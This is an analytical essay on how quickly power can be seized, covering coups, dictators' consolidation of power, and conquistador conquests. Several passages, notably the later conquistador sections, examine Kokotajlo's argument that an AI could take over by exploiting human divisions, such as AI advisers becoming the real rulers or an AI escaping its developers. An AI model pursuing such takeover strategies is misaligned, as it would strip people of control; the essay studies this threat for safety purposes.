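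The leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup had more resources than almost any other plotters in history, but they could not turn them into control of the country. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, and they formally controlled nearly every armed man in the country. But at a televised press conference their nominal leader's hands visibly shook, and the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, standing on a tank and denouncing them. Officers began to doubt that the coup would succeed, and it ended two days later.

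A coup that appears to be succeeding can appear to have failed within hours. In Benin in December 2025, the plotters broadcast from the national television station, occupied a military camp and took the two most senior army officers hostage. Then Nigeria sent fighter jets, and other West African states sent troops. According to Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*, anyone still undecided now concluded that the loyalists would win, and the police had to arrest only 14 people.

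Singh's account is persuasive but hard to test, because nobody records what officers expect while a coup is under way. When an attempt fails, its defenders can always say afterwards that the plotters did not create the right expectations. Soldiers' preferences probably matter more when the plotters need them to shoot at a crowd, because many will refuse no matter who is winning.

### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

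President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on live television at about 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and sympathising with North Korea. A decree issued soon afterwards banned all political activity, including the Assembly's.

The political scientist Arthur Goldsmith calls this kind of event a self-coup, which he defines in *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) as a rapid move by a sitting leader to overthrow his own government and illegitimately keep or extend his power. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, so their figures don't include Yoon's attempt.

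Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it. Yoon therefore had to keep 151 members from meeting and voting. Special forces began landing at the Assembly by helicopter shortly before midnight, when many members were already inside. Others climbed over the fence, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, streamed his climb live. Staff blocked the corridors with furniture. At about 1 a.m. all 190 members present voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's party. The soldiers began to leave, and Yoon gave in at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after the attempt began.

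The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. The commander did not do it, and Yoon denied giving the order. Yoon had told very few people about his plan, and the general he had chosen to run martial law said he learned of it from the television. Secrecy kept anyone from stopping Yoon in advance, but it also left hardly any officer with a reason to believe the others would go along. Every plotter faces some version of this problem, because he has to hide the coup from almost everyone until it starts and then convince them within about an hour that it will succeed.

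Yoon did not control the broadcasts once the coup attempt started, so television stations kept reporting. Protesters assembled immediately, according to OpEdNews' *The Coup This Time*. The Assembly's vote to end martial law also gave soldiers a clear and lawful reason to stop, and each could see that the others had it too. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, investigators arrested him in January, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection.

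If the helicopters had arrived an hour earlier, the Assembly might not have got its majority into the building, and the officers who hesitated would have seen a president who seemed to be winning.

### The allies who can depose a dictator

After a plotter takes power, the people who helped him could still remove him. The Council on Foreign Relations advises American officials who want to reverse a coup to isolate its leaders at once, before they consolidate power. Colleagues who want to remove a new ruler also have to act before he consolidates, and they are much closer to him than foreign officials are.

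The political scientist Milan Svolik found that regime insiders removed 205 of the 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Popular uprisings removed only 32.

Svolik models the relationship between a dictator and the allies he governs with as a long negotiation in which each side can hurt the other. The dictator is always tempted to take more than his share of power, for example by giving a loyal cousin command of the capital's garrison. If his allies find out in time, they can try to overthrow him, but they see only part of what he does, and they would probably be killed if the rebellion failed. Each time he succeeds in taking more power, the next rebellion becomes less likely to work. Eventually his allies can no longer constrain him by threatening to rebel, and most of them keep their positions because he finds them useful. Svolik calls a dictator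 who reaches that point an established autocrat.

Put in numbers, the allies should rebel if

$$sG > (1-s)L$$

where $s$ is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, $G$ is what they gain from a success, and $L$ is what they lose from a failure. Let $G$ be 35 and $L$ be 65, so that rebellion is worthwhile only if $s$ is above 0.65. At first $s$ is 0.9, and each grab that succeeds lowers it by 0.1. After three of them $s$ is 0.6, and the dictator is safe from his allies. If each attempted grab has an even chance of ending in his overthrow, then only one dictator in eight gets that far. (These numbers are an illustration and do not come from Svolik, but he too finds that few dictators become established.)

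A dictator could stop grabbing power and share it honestly, but his allies would have trouble believing that he had. The economist Roger Myerson's *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) is about why anyone would support a contender for power who may not reward them once he has won. Myerson argues that the contender has to govern with a council of supporters who could bring him down together if he cheated one of them. Their ability to depose him makes his promises credible, so he has a good reason to accept it while he is gaining power, though he would like to get rid of it afterwards.

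Madagascar's president Andry Rajoelina never got rid of the elite army unit that helped bring him to power in March 2009. The same unit forced him out in October 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel*. UNDP's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026) reports that the unit joined mass protests against him on 11 October, announced on 14 October that it was taking control of the state, and had its colonel sworn in as interim president on 17 October.

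Rulers have standard ways to guard against coups, but each has a drawback. One is to give political loyalists jobs that require competence, a practice that *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) covers in its survey of research on dictators. An able general wins more battles, but he is also better at staging a coup. Another method is to favour one part of the army over the rest. In Niger, allAfrica reports, the presidential guard has received the best equipment and the safest postings since the coup, while regular units have been losing men to jihadist groups. The soldiers who mutinied in August 2026 were apparently from the front, and the loyalists needed help from Russia's Africa Corps to stop them.

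### Coalitions of 3, 4 and 5

In 2008, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled which members of a ruling group can safely turn on which others. Each member has a certain strength, and any set of members with more than half the group's total strength can expel the rest. Nobody can make a binding promise, so those who remain may then turn on each other.

Suppose three men have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them together have more than half of the total of 12.

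1. If 3 and 4 expel 5, the total falls to 7. The man with 4 now has more than half and expels the man with 3.
2. If 3 and 5 expel 4, the man with 5 then expels the man with 3.
3. If 4 and 5 expel 3, the man with 5 then expels the man with 4.

If two of the three removed the third, the weaker of the two would be the next victim. He therefore refuses to take part, and all three stay in power even if they don't like or trust one another.

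If three men have strengths of 3, 4 and 10, the strongest has more than half the total, so he expels the other two and rules alone.

It is interesting to follow the man with 5 as he gets stronger. He can rule alone once he has more than 7, which is the strength of the other two combined, so they ought to stop him before then. But when he is at 6.9 the man with 3 still has no good reason to help, because the man with 4 would expel him afterwards. If the two weaker men had 3.5 each, neither could expel the other, and they could safely combine. So a rising leader benefits from inequality among his colleagues. (The published model keeps strengths fixed, so this is an extension of it.)

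Being the strongest can also be dangerous. If a man with strength 10 joins the original three, the total is 22 and he has just under half. The other three have a combined strength of 12 and know they can live together once he is gone, so they expel him.

The model assumes that everyone knows how strong everyone is. Real politicians often misjudge this, and many dictators rose with the help of colleagues who thought they were stronger than the future dictator.

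If the model is even roughly right, a leader may be in more danger at 45 percent than at 20, but once he passes half, the rest is easy to gain. Power inside a state therefore does not always get harder to gain as it grows, which conflicts with the first step of the argument from history. Fodor makes a similar point about laws that constrain an AI only until it can defy them. The first step fits contests between states better, because a conqueror who defeats one neighbour often has several more to face.

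### Hitler, 1919–34

Adolf Hitler joined the German Workers' Party, which then had a few dozen active members, in September 1919. He became its leader in July 1921. In November 1923 he tried to seize power in Munich by force. The police stopped his march by firing on it, and he spent most of 1924 in prison.

He then decided to compete in elections, but for years the Nazis did badly. They won 2.6 percent of the vote in May 1928. After the Depression began, they won 18 percent in September 1930 and 37 percent in July 1932, which made them the largest party. They fell to 33 percent that November, and many people thought they had passed their peak.

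President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, at the head of a cabinet with only two other Nazis in it. The conservative politician Franz von Papen, who arranged this, expected to have Hitler pushed into a corner within two months. The rest went very quickly:

- 28 February 1933: after a fire in the parliament building, an emergency decree suspends civil liberties, and the police arrest thousands of Communists.
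- 23 March: parliament passes the Enabling Act, which lets the cabinet make laws without it. Only the Social Democrats vote against.
- 14 July: a new law makes the Nazis the only legal party.
- 30 June 1934: Hitler has the leaders of the SA, his own party's militia, murdered.
- 2 August 1934: Hindenburg dies. Hitler takes over the presidency, and soldiers swear an oath to him personally.

Hitler spent more than 13 years becoming someone whom Hindenburg might appoint chancellor. The Enabling Act passed 52 days after his appointment, and the armed forces swore their oath of loyalty to him 18 months after it.

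The murders Hitler ordered in June 1934 are an example of the consolidation problem Svolik describes. The SA had some three million members, while the peace treaty of 1919 limited the army to 100,000 men, and the SA's leader wanted to absorb the army. The generals supplied weapons and transport for the killings. This rid them of a rival, but it also meant Hitler no longer had to balance the army against the SA. Even so, the generals remained the one group that might have removed him. He didn't dismiss the war minister and the head of the army until February 1938, a few weeks before German troops entered Austria.

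### Stalin, 1922–38

Joseph Stalin had been a revolutionary for about two decades when he became general secretary of the Communist Party in April 1922. The job gave him a large say in who became a local party secretary, though his colleagues thought of it as mostly paperwork. The secretaries influenced who went to party congresses. The congresses elected the Central Committee, which chose the top leadership. After a few years, many of the people judging Stalin owed him their careers.

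In January 1923 the dying Lenin recommended that the party replace Stalin as general secretary. The other leaders heard this after Lenin's death in 1924 and kept Stalin anyway, largely because Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev were more worried about Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army. With Stalin's help they forced Trotsky out as war commissar in January 1925. By that December Stalin had a new ally, Nikolai Bukharin, and together they defeated Zinoviev and Kamenev. The party expelled Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev in late 1927. In July 1928 Bukharin secretly warned Kamenev that Stalin would destroy them all, but Kamenev no longer had any followers to offer. Bukharin lost his own seat in the Politburo, the party's top body, in November 1929.

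In the model of Acemoglu and his coauthors, Zinoviev would have refused to join Stalin against Trotsky because he would have foreseen that Stalin would turn on him next. In reality, Zinoviev did not foresee this because he thought he was the stronger partner.

Stalin took more than seven years to beat his rivals. He then spent much of the next nine making sure that nobody could replace him. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, said in 1956 that Stalin's police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee that the party elected in 1934. Most of the 98 had never opposed Stalin. The police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938 alone.

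Stalin also killed three of the army's five marshals and a large share of its senior officers. These purges made him safer from his own generals but weakened the Soviet Union against foreign armies. Many of the men who then commanded troops in the 1939 invasion of Finland were inexperienced.

### Chávez, 1982–2009

Hugo Chávez was an army captain when he founded a secret political group among Venezuelan officers in 1982. He led a coup attempt in February 1992. When it failed, he appeared on television for about a minute to tell the other rebels to surrender, and the broadcast made him famous. He spent two years in prison, then won the presidency in a free election in December 1998.

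Venezuela had been a democracy for four decades, and Chávez removed its checks one at a time:

- 1999: an elected assembly, with his supporters in more than 90 percent of the seats, writes a new constitution. It lengthens the presidential term from five years to six and allows immediate re-election.
- 2002–03: after a strike at the state oil company, he dismisses about 18,000 of its employees and takes control of its revenue.
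- 2004: his allies in the legislature enlarge the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and fill the new seats.
- 2007: the government takes the most popular opposition television channel off the public airwaves.
- February 2009: voters abolish term limits in a referendum, 14 months after they narrowly rejected a similar proposal.

All of this could still have been reversed at the time. In April 2002, after a day of deadly protests, generals removed Chávez, and a businessman, Pedro Carmona, declared himself president and dissolved the legislature and the Supreme Court. This alarmed some officers who had supported the coup. Loyal soldiers retook the palace, and Chávez was back after about two days. He also had to win a recall vote in 2004.

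Davidson tells Filan that it is hard to say when such a leader has carried out a coup. When Chávez died in office in 2013, most observers would still have hesitated to call Venezuela a full dictatorship. Many of them stopped hesitating in 2017, when his successor, Nicolás Maduro, used a new assembly to sideline a legislature that the opposition had won. The gradual pace may have helped Chávez, because most of the people who could have resisted did not think any single step was worth a civil war.

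### What set the pace

| Leader | Becoming eligible | Main change of control | Later consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler | September 1919 to January 1933 (13 years) | January 1933 to August 1934 (18 months) | Army leadership, 1938 |
| Stalin | About 1901 to April 1922 (21 years) | April 1922 to November 1929 (7½ years) | Purges, to 1938 |
| Chávez | 1982 to February 1999 (16 years) | February 1999 to February 2009 (10 years) | Continued by his successor |

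The dates are partly a matter of judgement. Someone could argue that Stalin became a contender only when Lenin fell ill, or that Chávez had control once he had the oil money.

Hitler, Stalin and Chávez each spent more than a decade getting into a position to take control of their countries, but the slowest takeover then took almost seven times as long as the fastest. Hitler had an emergency decree, a frightened public and a militia many times larger than the army. Stalin had to wait for his appointees to rise and his rivals to fall out. Chávez needed elections, which came at most once every year or two.

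Much of the delay came from working through other people. A ruler who wants to replace a thousand judges or colonels has to find a thousand replacements and learn which of them he can trust, often by watching what they do when he is weak. How quickly anyone could do this depends heavily on whether AI could do these people's work. Some of the delay came only from waiting for dates set by law, and an actor who did not care about appearing legal could have skipped the wait, at the risk of provoking the resistance that Yoon met.

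Hitler's rise also sped up. He gained almost no power in his first nine years, then went from 2.6 percent of the vote to complete control of the government in the next six. In the growth equation, that looks more like an exponent above 1 than below it, although the Depression was part of the cause. His power could not keep growing in the same way, because by August 1934 he had little left to take in Germany, and further growth meant dealing with other states.

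### Studying only the winners

The table contains only three men, all of whom succeeded, so it can't show that a would-be dictator needs about fifteen years of preparation. People who failed may have prepared for just as long. Suppose that of 8,000 ambitious young officers, one in a hundred (80) gets an important command, one in five of those (16) attempts a coup, half of the attempts succeed, and one of the eight successful officers becomes an established autocrat. His biographer can find out that his rise took 25 years, but we would learn more about how hard it was from the other 7,999 careers.

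The same problem affects the evidence on consolidation. Svolik finds that dictators face less risk of a coup the longer they have lasted, which fits his theory that they accumulate power. But the average risk could fall even if no dictator ever became safer, because the inept ones tend to lose power first. Suppose half of dictators are inept and have a 30 percent chance of losing power each year, while the other half are skilful and have a 5 percent chance. In the first year the average risk is 17.5 percent. After ten years nearly all the inept ones have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is about 6 percent. The purges and rigged appointments of real dictators are good evidence that some of them make themselves safer, but we can't tell how much from the falling average alone.

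Looking only at people who succeeded can also make their preparation seem more useful than it was. In 1928 Hitler had been in politics for nine years and had fewer than a million votes. Without the Depression, he might have spent another nine years in the same position. He spent some of the 13 years before he became chancellor building an organisation that could exploit a crisis, and some of them just waiting for one.

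Accounts of how people gain power also tend to leave out those who took it quickly and then lost it. Paul-Henri Damiba, a lieutenant colonel in Burkina Faso, overthrew the president in about two days in January 2022. Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew him that September, but the statistics still count Damiba as a success because he lasted much longer than a week.

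## When has power been won quickly, and why?

Coup plotters can move quickly because they already belong to the state they want to seize. Hernán Cortés was an outsider, yet the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell 28 months after he landed on the coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. When he arrived, he knew the Aztec empire only from rumours and could speak to its people only through interpreters.

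In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo used this conquest and two others, Francisco Pizarro's in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque's in the Indian Ocean, to argue that an AI might take over much of the world without being overwhelmingly superior to its opponents. All three men started with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources. Kokotajlo thinks their technology and diplomatic skill were better, but not that much better. They also spent a surprising amount of time fighting other Europeans.

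He was arguing against a model that he describes in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. In that model, an AI begins in a laboratory with almost no money or soldiers, so it would need godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

| Leader | Period | Europeans | Local allies | What he held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | April 1519 to August 1521 | About 500 at the landing, about 1,000 at the final siege | 80,000 to 200,000 | Tenochtitlan and the allegiance of much of central Mexico |
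| Pizarro | November 1532 to November 1533 | 168 at first, a few hundred by the end | Thousands, with no reliable count | Cuzco, and a claim to the Inca empire through a puppet ruler |
| Albuquerque | 1510 to 1515 | Usually 1,000 to 1,700 in an attack | A few hundred to a few thousand | The ports of Goa, Melaka and Hormuz |

The figures for allies and enemies are rough, partly because European chroniclers often exaggerated how outnumbered their side was. Some Portuguese writers claimed that about 100 of their countrymen defended Cochin, in southern India, against 80,000 men in 1504. According to de Jesus (2021), in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, there were at most about 5,000 attackers, and Cochin's own small army fought alongside some 130 Portuguese.

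### Mexico, 1519–21

Cortés found allies on his way inland. The most important was Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never subdued. Its warriors fought him at first, then joined him. He reached Tenochtitlan in November 1519, claiming to be the ambassador of a king who ruled most of the world, and within days he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage.

It is unclear how much Cortés controlled over the next seven months. According to the encyclopedia entry *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)*, Moctezuma continued to govern from captivity and even to take part in human sacrifices. In May 1520 Cortés had to leave for the coast to face a force about twice the size of his own. The governor of Cuba, whose orders Cortés had defied, had sent it to arrest him. Cortés defeated the force and recruited the survivors.

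While Cortés was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. The nobles elected Cuitláhuac to replace his brother Moctezuma. Moctezuma died soon afterwards, and the Spaniards fought their way out of the city with heavy losses. They might not have survived if Tlaxcala had refused to take them in.

Cortés came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. By Kokotajlo's figures, there were between 80,000 and 300,000 defenders. The two sides were therefore roughly similar in size, and about 99 percent of the attackers were from Mexico.

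Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that many local people saw the war as a civil war among themselves, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Historians have increasingly accepted this view. Dyck (2024) reviews eight books on the conquests in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* and thinks it misleading even to ask how a few Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. Restall now regrets using the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often sought out the Spaniards for their own purposes.

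This is a strong objection to the story of 500 men defeating millions, but a weaker one to Kokotajlo's argument, because his talk describes takeover as mainly diplomatic. A would-be conqueror has to look like a better ally than his rivals. He can begin by winning a small battle, and each victory brings him allies for the next. This is the positive feedback that Schweller found in bandwagoning, and while it lasts, power gets easier to gain as it grows.

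Support can also be lost quickly. After the defenders beat back an assault at the end of June 1521, most of Cortés's allies went home. Aztec priests had promised that their gods would destroy the Spaniards within days. When this didn't happen, the allies returned. They behaved much like the officers in Singh's account of coups, who want to be on the winning side.

The Spaniards ended up in charge of a coalition in which they were about 1 percent of the soldiers, perhaps partly because they were newcomers. Tlaxcala's neighbours had fought it for generations and would probably not have accepted it as their leader, whereas nobody had an old grievance against Cortés. Few of his allies could have known what Spanish rule would be like. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies, although Tlaxcala kept some privileges.

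### Peru, 1532–72

Pizarro knew more beforehand about what might work. He had met Cortés before he set out, as Kokotajlo notes in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a follow-up for which he read a long history of the conquests. The Incas had never heard that the Aztecs had fallen.

The Incas were also in the middle of a crisis. In the 1520s an epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Two other sons then fought a civil war, and one of them, Atahualpa, had just won it when Pizarro arrived. Atahualpa let the 168 Spaniards march past his mountain forts, and on 16 November 1532 he came to meet them in the town of Cajamarca with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards ambushed them and captured him.

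The Inca empire was highly centralised, so whoever held the emperor could use his chain of command. Atahualpa gave orders from captivity for eight months, and his generals mostly obeyed them, even though they had far more soldiers than Pizarro. The Spaniards killed Atahualpa in July 1533 and entered Cuzco, the capital, that November. Many people there had supported Atahualpa's brother against him and were glad to see his men defeated. Other groups, including the Cañari, joined the Spaniards because they resented Inca rule. The Cañari sent thousands of warriors on the campaign in the north.

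A captured ruler is useful to his captors only while people obey him. In Mexico the nobles ended Moctezuma's usefulness by electing someone else. In Peru the Spaniards tried to avoid this by choosing Atahualpa's successors themselves. The first, his brother Túpac Huallpa, died within months, on the way to Cuzco. The Spaniards then installed Atahualpa's young half-brother, Manco Inca.

In 1536 Manco escaped and besieged Cuzco with a very large army. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the city. By then the Incas had learned a lot about their enemy. Dyck mentions Incas capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. Manco retreated to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains beyond Cuzco, where an independent Inca state survived until 1572.

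The conquest of Peru took either one year or forty, depending on what counts as conquest. Restall uses the term "myth of completion" for the belief that the Spanish finished their conquests in the 1520s and 1530s. Kokotajlo replies that people have been conquered once they no longer have a realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst consequences come decades later. That seems like the right test for a takeover, but by that test the conquest took more than one year, because Manco came close to winning in 1536. The Incas' last good chance probably passed in about 1537, which is still less than five years after Cajamarca.

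### Ports in the Indian Ocean

Albuquerque aimed to take the ports through which Indian Ocean trade passed. He captured Goa, on India's west coast, in 1510; Melaka, near present-day Singapore, in 1511; and Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. His attack on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed in 1513, so Kokotajlo is too generous in writing that Albuquerque had completed his plan by that year.

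The Portuguese had a much larger advantage at sea than on land, because their ships could carry heavy guns and survive firing them. In 1547 their governor João de Castro landed near the Indian city of Broach with about 1,800 men and advanced on a force of around 5,000 under the sultan of Gujarat. The sultan's men fell back, and Castro turned around when he realised they were drawing him away from his ships.

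Other states also acquired or copied Portuguese guns. In 1546 a Portuguese official complained that the kingdoms around Cochin had acquired more than 130 cannons bearing the Portuguese king's coat of arms. Chinese officers copied Portuguese guns they had seized, and China defeated a Portuguese fleet in 1522. De Jesus concludes that Portuguese military superiority was clearest in the first two decades of the sixteenth century and had largely disappeared on land by the 1540s.

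Albuquerque may have succeeded partly because he did not try to conquer an empire. *Myths of military revolution* (Sharman, 2018) attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to Europeans' deference to powerful states elsewhere. The great land powers of Asia had little reason to unite against people who wanted harbours. Levy and Thompson found the same about leading sea powers in Europe.

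De Jesus sees little value in comparing the Portuguese in Asia with Cortés and Pizarro. But the comparison matters a lot to Kokotajlo, because he uses Albuquerque as his main answer to the most common objection to his argument.

### How much was disease?

One objection is that smallpox, rather than skill or technology, defeated the Aztecs and the Incas. People in the Americas had no immunity to it, while most of the Spaniards did. Kokotajlo answers that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories. That is true, but Albuquerque gained only ports, so his victories show less than the conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas about how a small group could gain control of millions of people.

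Cortés made major gains before smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, apparently with the force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. By then he had allied with Tlaxcala, entered Tenochtitlan and taken Moctezuma hostage. Later that year smallpox killed Cuitláhuac, who had been emperor for less than three months, but it also killed many of Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies, including one of their leaders.

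After reading William Prescott's longer history, from the 1840s, Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at more than 10 percent, and possibly more than 50. He had registered his predictions before he started the book. Prescott wrote in a tradition that credits conquest to great captains and superior Europeans, which the historians in Dyck's review are trying to escape. His book probably makes the Spaniards' own efforts look more decisive than they were, though the evidence for when the epidemic struck does not depend on it.

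In Peru the disease came first and led to the civil war. Even there, the loss of life alone cannot explain Pizarro's success. If the epidemic had killed half the people in an empire of ten million, he would still have had about 30,000 potential opponents for every Spaniard. The epidemic helped him more by killing the emperor and his heir, which left the empire divided just as he arrived. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans between 1347 and 1351, yet no small group of adventurers took over France. This is only weak evidence that mass death alone is not enough, because no foreigners with unfamiliar weapons landed in France at the time.

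Disease may have mattered most after the fighting. The population of central Mexico fell by perhaps 80 to 90 percent over the following century, while more Spaniards kept arriving. Allies who might have turned on them in 1530 or 1550 were dead. Kokotajlo himself suggests that disease might have helped the Spaniards betray their allies and dominate the region. (An AI could not catch any human disease, so this part of the analogy is not very reassuring.)

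### Who kept the power

The conquistadors received some outside help, though Kokotajlo stresses how little support they had from home. No royal army crossed the Atlantic to help Cortés, but several hundred of the men who came to arrest him joined him instead, and other ships brought him horses and gunpowder. Albuquerque had regular fleets from Lisbon. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque also benefited from representing a distant king who might send more soldiers, whether or not he intended to.

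Cortés's power in Mexico also depended on the Spanish king. In 1519 Cortés had founded a town on the Mexican coast so that its council could elect him captain, which put him directly under the crown instead of the governor of Cuba. The king made him governor of the new territory in 1522. In 1524 Cortés marched to Honduras to deal with a rebellious subordinate, and when he returned in 1526 he found other people running the government. He sailed to Spain to ask to be viceroy. The king gave him titles and an enormous amount of land instead, and later sent someone else to rule Mexico.

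Pizarro's Spanish rivals murdered him in 1541. His brother Gonzalo then led a revolt and ruled Peru for several years in defiance of the king, until a royal official arrived with almost no troops and offered pardons. Gonzalo's men deserted him on the battlefield in 1548, and the official had him beheaded. In 1515, Albuquerque learned on his way back to Goa that the Portuguese king had replaced him with a personal enemy, and he died within sight of the harbour.

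The conquistadors are therefore poor examples of how fast one person can gain lasting power, though they do show how fast a large population can lose its independence. The crown could discipline them because they depended on it for titles, supplies and the rewards their soldiers hoped for. An AI that had escaped its developers might have no such superior.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. After choosing Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that someone else had done something similar around the same time, and he soon found Albuquerque. This is some evidence that the successes were not a coincidence. But searching for successful conquerors doesn't reveal how many others tried and failed. When an audience member asked about this, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

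Some expeditions did end that way, but others met people who defeated them:

- 1517: Francisco Hernández de Córdoba lands in Yucatán with about 110 men. Maya warriors kill about half of them, and he dies of his wounds.
- 1527–46: Francisco de Montejo tries twice to conquer Yucatán and gives up. His son takes the north of the peninsula at the third attempt, but the last independent Maya kingdom holds out until 1697.
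- 1528: Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, marches into Florida with about 300 men. Four of them reach Mexico eight years later.
- 1528–56: the Welsers, a German banking family, govern Venezuela and search for gold. They find no rich empire and lose the colony.
- 1534: Alvarado takes 500 Spaniards and thousands of Guatemalans to the northern part of the Inca empire. Many freeze to death in the Andes. Pizarro's partner has got there first and pays Alvarado to hand over most of his men and go home.
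- 1539–43: Hernando de Soto leads about 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States. He dies on the way, and about half of the others survive.
- 1553: in southern Chile, the Mapuche kill the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. Half a century later they have destroyed every Spanish town south of the Biobío River.

Some of these failures are weaker evidence against Kokotajlo's argument than others. Narváez and de Soto found no empire to take over, and Alvarado lost out to other Spaniards. Kokotajlo also leaves out at least one fast success. Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada lost most of his men on the way to the highlands of Colombia in 1536–37, then conquered the Muisca with fewer than 200. Still, even with horses, steel and experience, the Spaniards could not win quickly in Yucatán or southern Chile.

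In the discussion under Kokotajlo's follow-up, a critic argues that the Maya of Yucatán were harder to conquer because they were divided into many small states. Defeating one state gave the Spaniards control of only a small area. Central Mexico and Peru, by contrast, each had a single empire to capture and many people who wanted it to fall. Division seems to help an invader most when there is also a central authority he can take over.

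### What the fast conquests had in common

In Mexico and Peru, the Spaniards faced divided opponents who did not understand the threat. The Spaniards could capture each empire's central authority, and they had advantages that the defenders could not copy in time. The slower and less complete conquests lacked at least one of these conditions.

| Place | Divided opponents | Unfamiliar threat | Central authority to capture | Advantage that defenders could not copy in time | Result |
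|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Capital taken in 28 months |
| Peru | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Capital taken in 12 months |
| Indian Ocean | Yes | At first | Only in each port | At sea, for a few decades | Three ports in five years |
| Yucatán | Yes | Less so after 1517 | No | Partly | Northern part taken in 19 years |
| Southern Chile | Yes | Less so | No | No, the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback | Spain never conquered it |

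These ratings are judgements, and anyone who chooses conditions after seeing the results will find some that fit. But each condition speeds up conquest in a fairly clear way. An invader can recruit soldiers from divided opponents and govern through a captured ruler. People facing an unfamiliar threat make mistakes they would not repeat, such as Atahualpa's decision to meet Pizarro in person. Qin's opponents were also divided, but they knew Qin well and could fight in much the same way, and Qin took more than a century to conquer them.

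Time partly determined what defenders could copy. The Aztecs could see how dangerous horsemen were, but Kokotajlo thinks they never quite mastered using long pikes against them, which might have done more than anything else to stop the Spaniards. They could not breed horses or learn to make steel in two years, whereas the Mapuche had decades to capture horses and learn to ride them.

Kokotajlo thinks an AI could find similar opportunities by exploiting existing conflicts between people, even if AI progress were slow and people controlled most other AI systems. He imagines a war in which one side relies on AI advisers and wins, but the advisers are the real rulers by the end. He also expects that AI systems could compete fiercely with one another and still take over, as the conquistadors did. People are divided enough that an AI could plausibly exploit their conflicts. Whether it would have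 an advantage that people could not copy is less clear, and depends on what greater intelligence can do.

Defenders can do more about the unfamiliarity of the threat than about the other conditions. In 1852 Dutch traders told the Japanese government that an American naval squadron was coming. When Commodore Matthew Perry arrived the next year with steamships and guns that Japan could not match, the shogun's government kept its leaders away from him and negotiated through officials. Japan had to sign unfavourable treaties, and the shogun's government fell in 1868, but the country stayed independent and built a modern army and navy within a few decades. Perry had not come to conquer Japan, so it faced an easier test than Atahualpa did.

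## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

Nothing suggests that Cortés and Pizarro were much cleverer than Moctezuma and Atahualpa. The machine Bostrom imagined would be much cleverer than anyone, and he expected this to matter a great deal. Ernest Davis objects in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book, that more intelligence need not mean correspondingly more power.

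### The elephant and the mouse

Bostrom's main evidence is that humans dominate other animals. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on cognitive superpowers, he attributes this to a slightly expanded set of mental abilities. If a small change had such a large effect, a bigger one might put a machine as far above us as we are above mice.

Davis replied that brains had grown far more in size and complexity before humans appeared, and that no earlier animal had gained comparable power from that growth. An elephant's brain weighs roughly ten thousand times as much as a mouse's, but elephants do not rule mice. Davis asked what would follow if a superintelligence were to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

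Some readers in the discussion under the guide thought Bostrom had picked the wrong cause, and that people became powerful because they could store what they learned and teach it to their children. Humans 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do, but they had no cities, metals or writing. Another reader pointed out that those humans had already spread over most of the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Individual intelligence may have been enough for fire, clothing and stone tools, while most of what came later depended on accumulated knowledge.

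This explanation is only partly reassuring. An AI would not have to accumulate human knowledge from scratch, because companies train their models on much of what people have written down. But much human power consists of things other than text, such as factories, trained workers and officials who are used to obeying orders. Even a genius with every engineering textbook could not make a microchip without equipment and trained workers.

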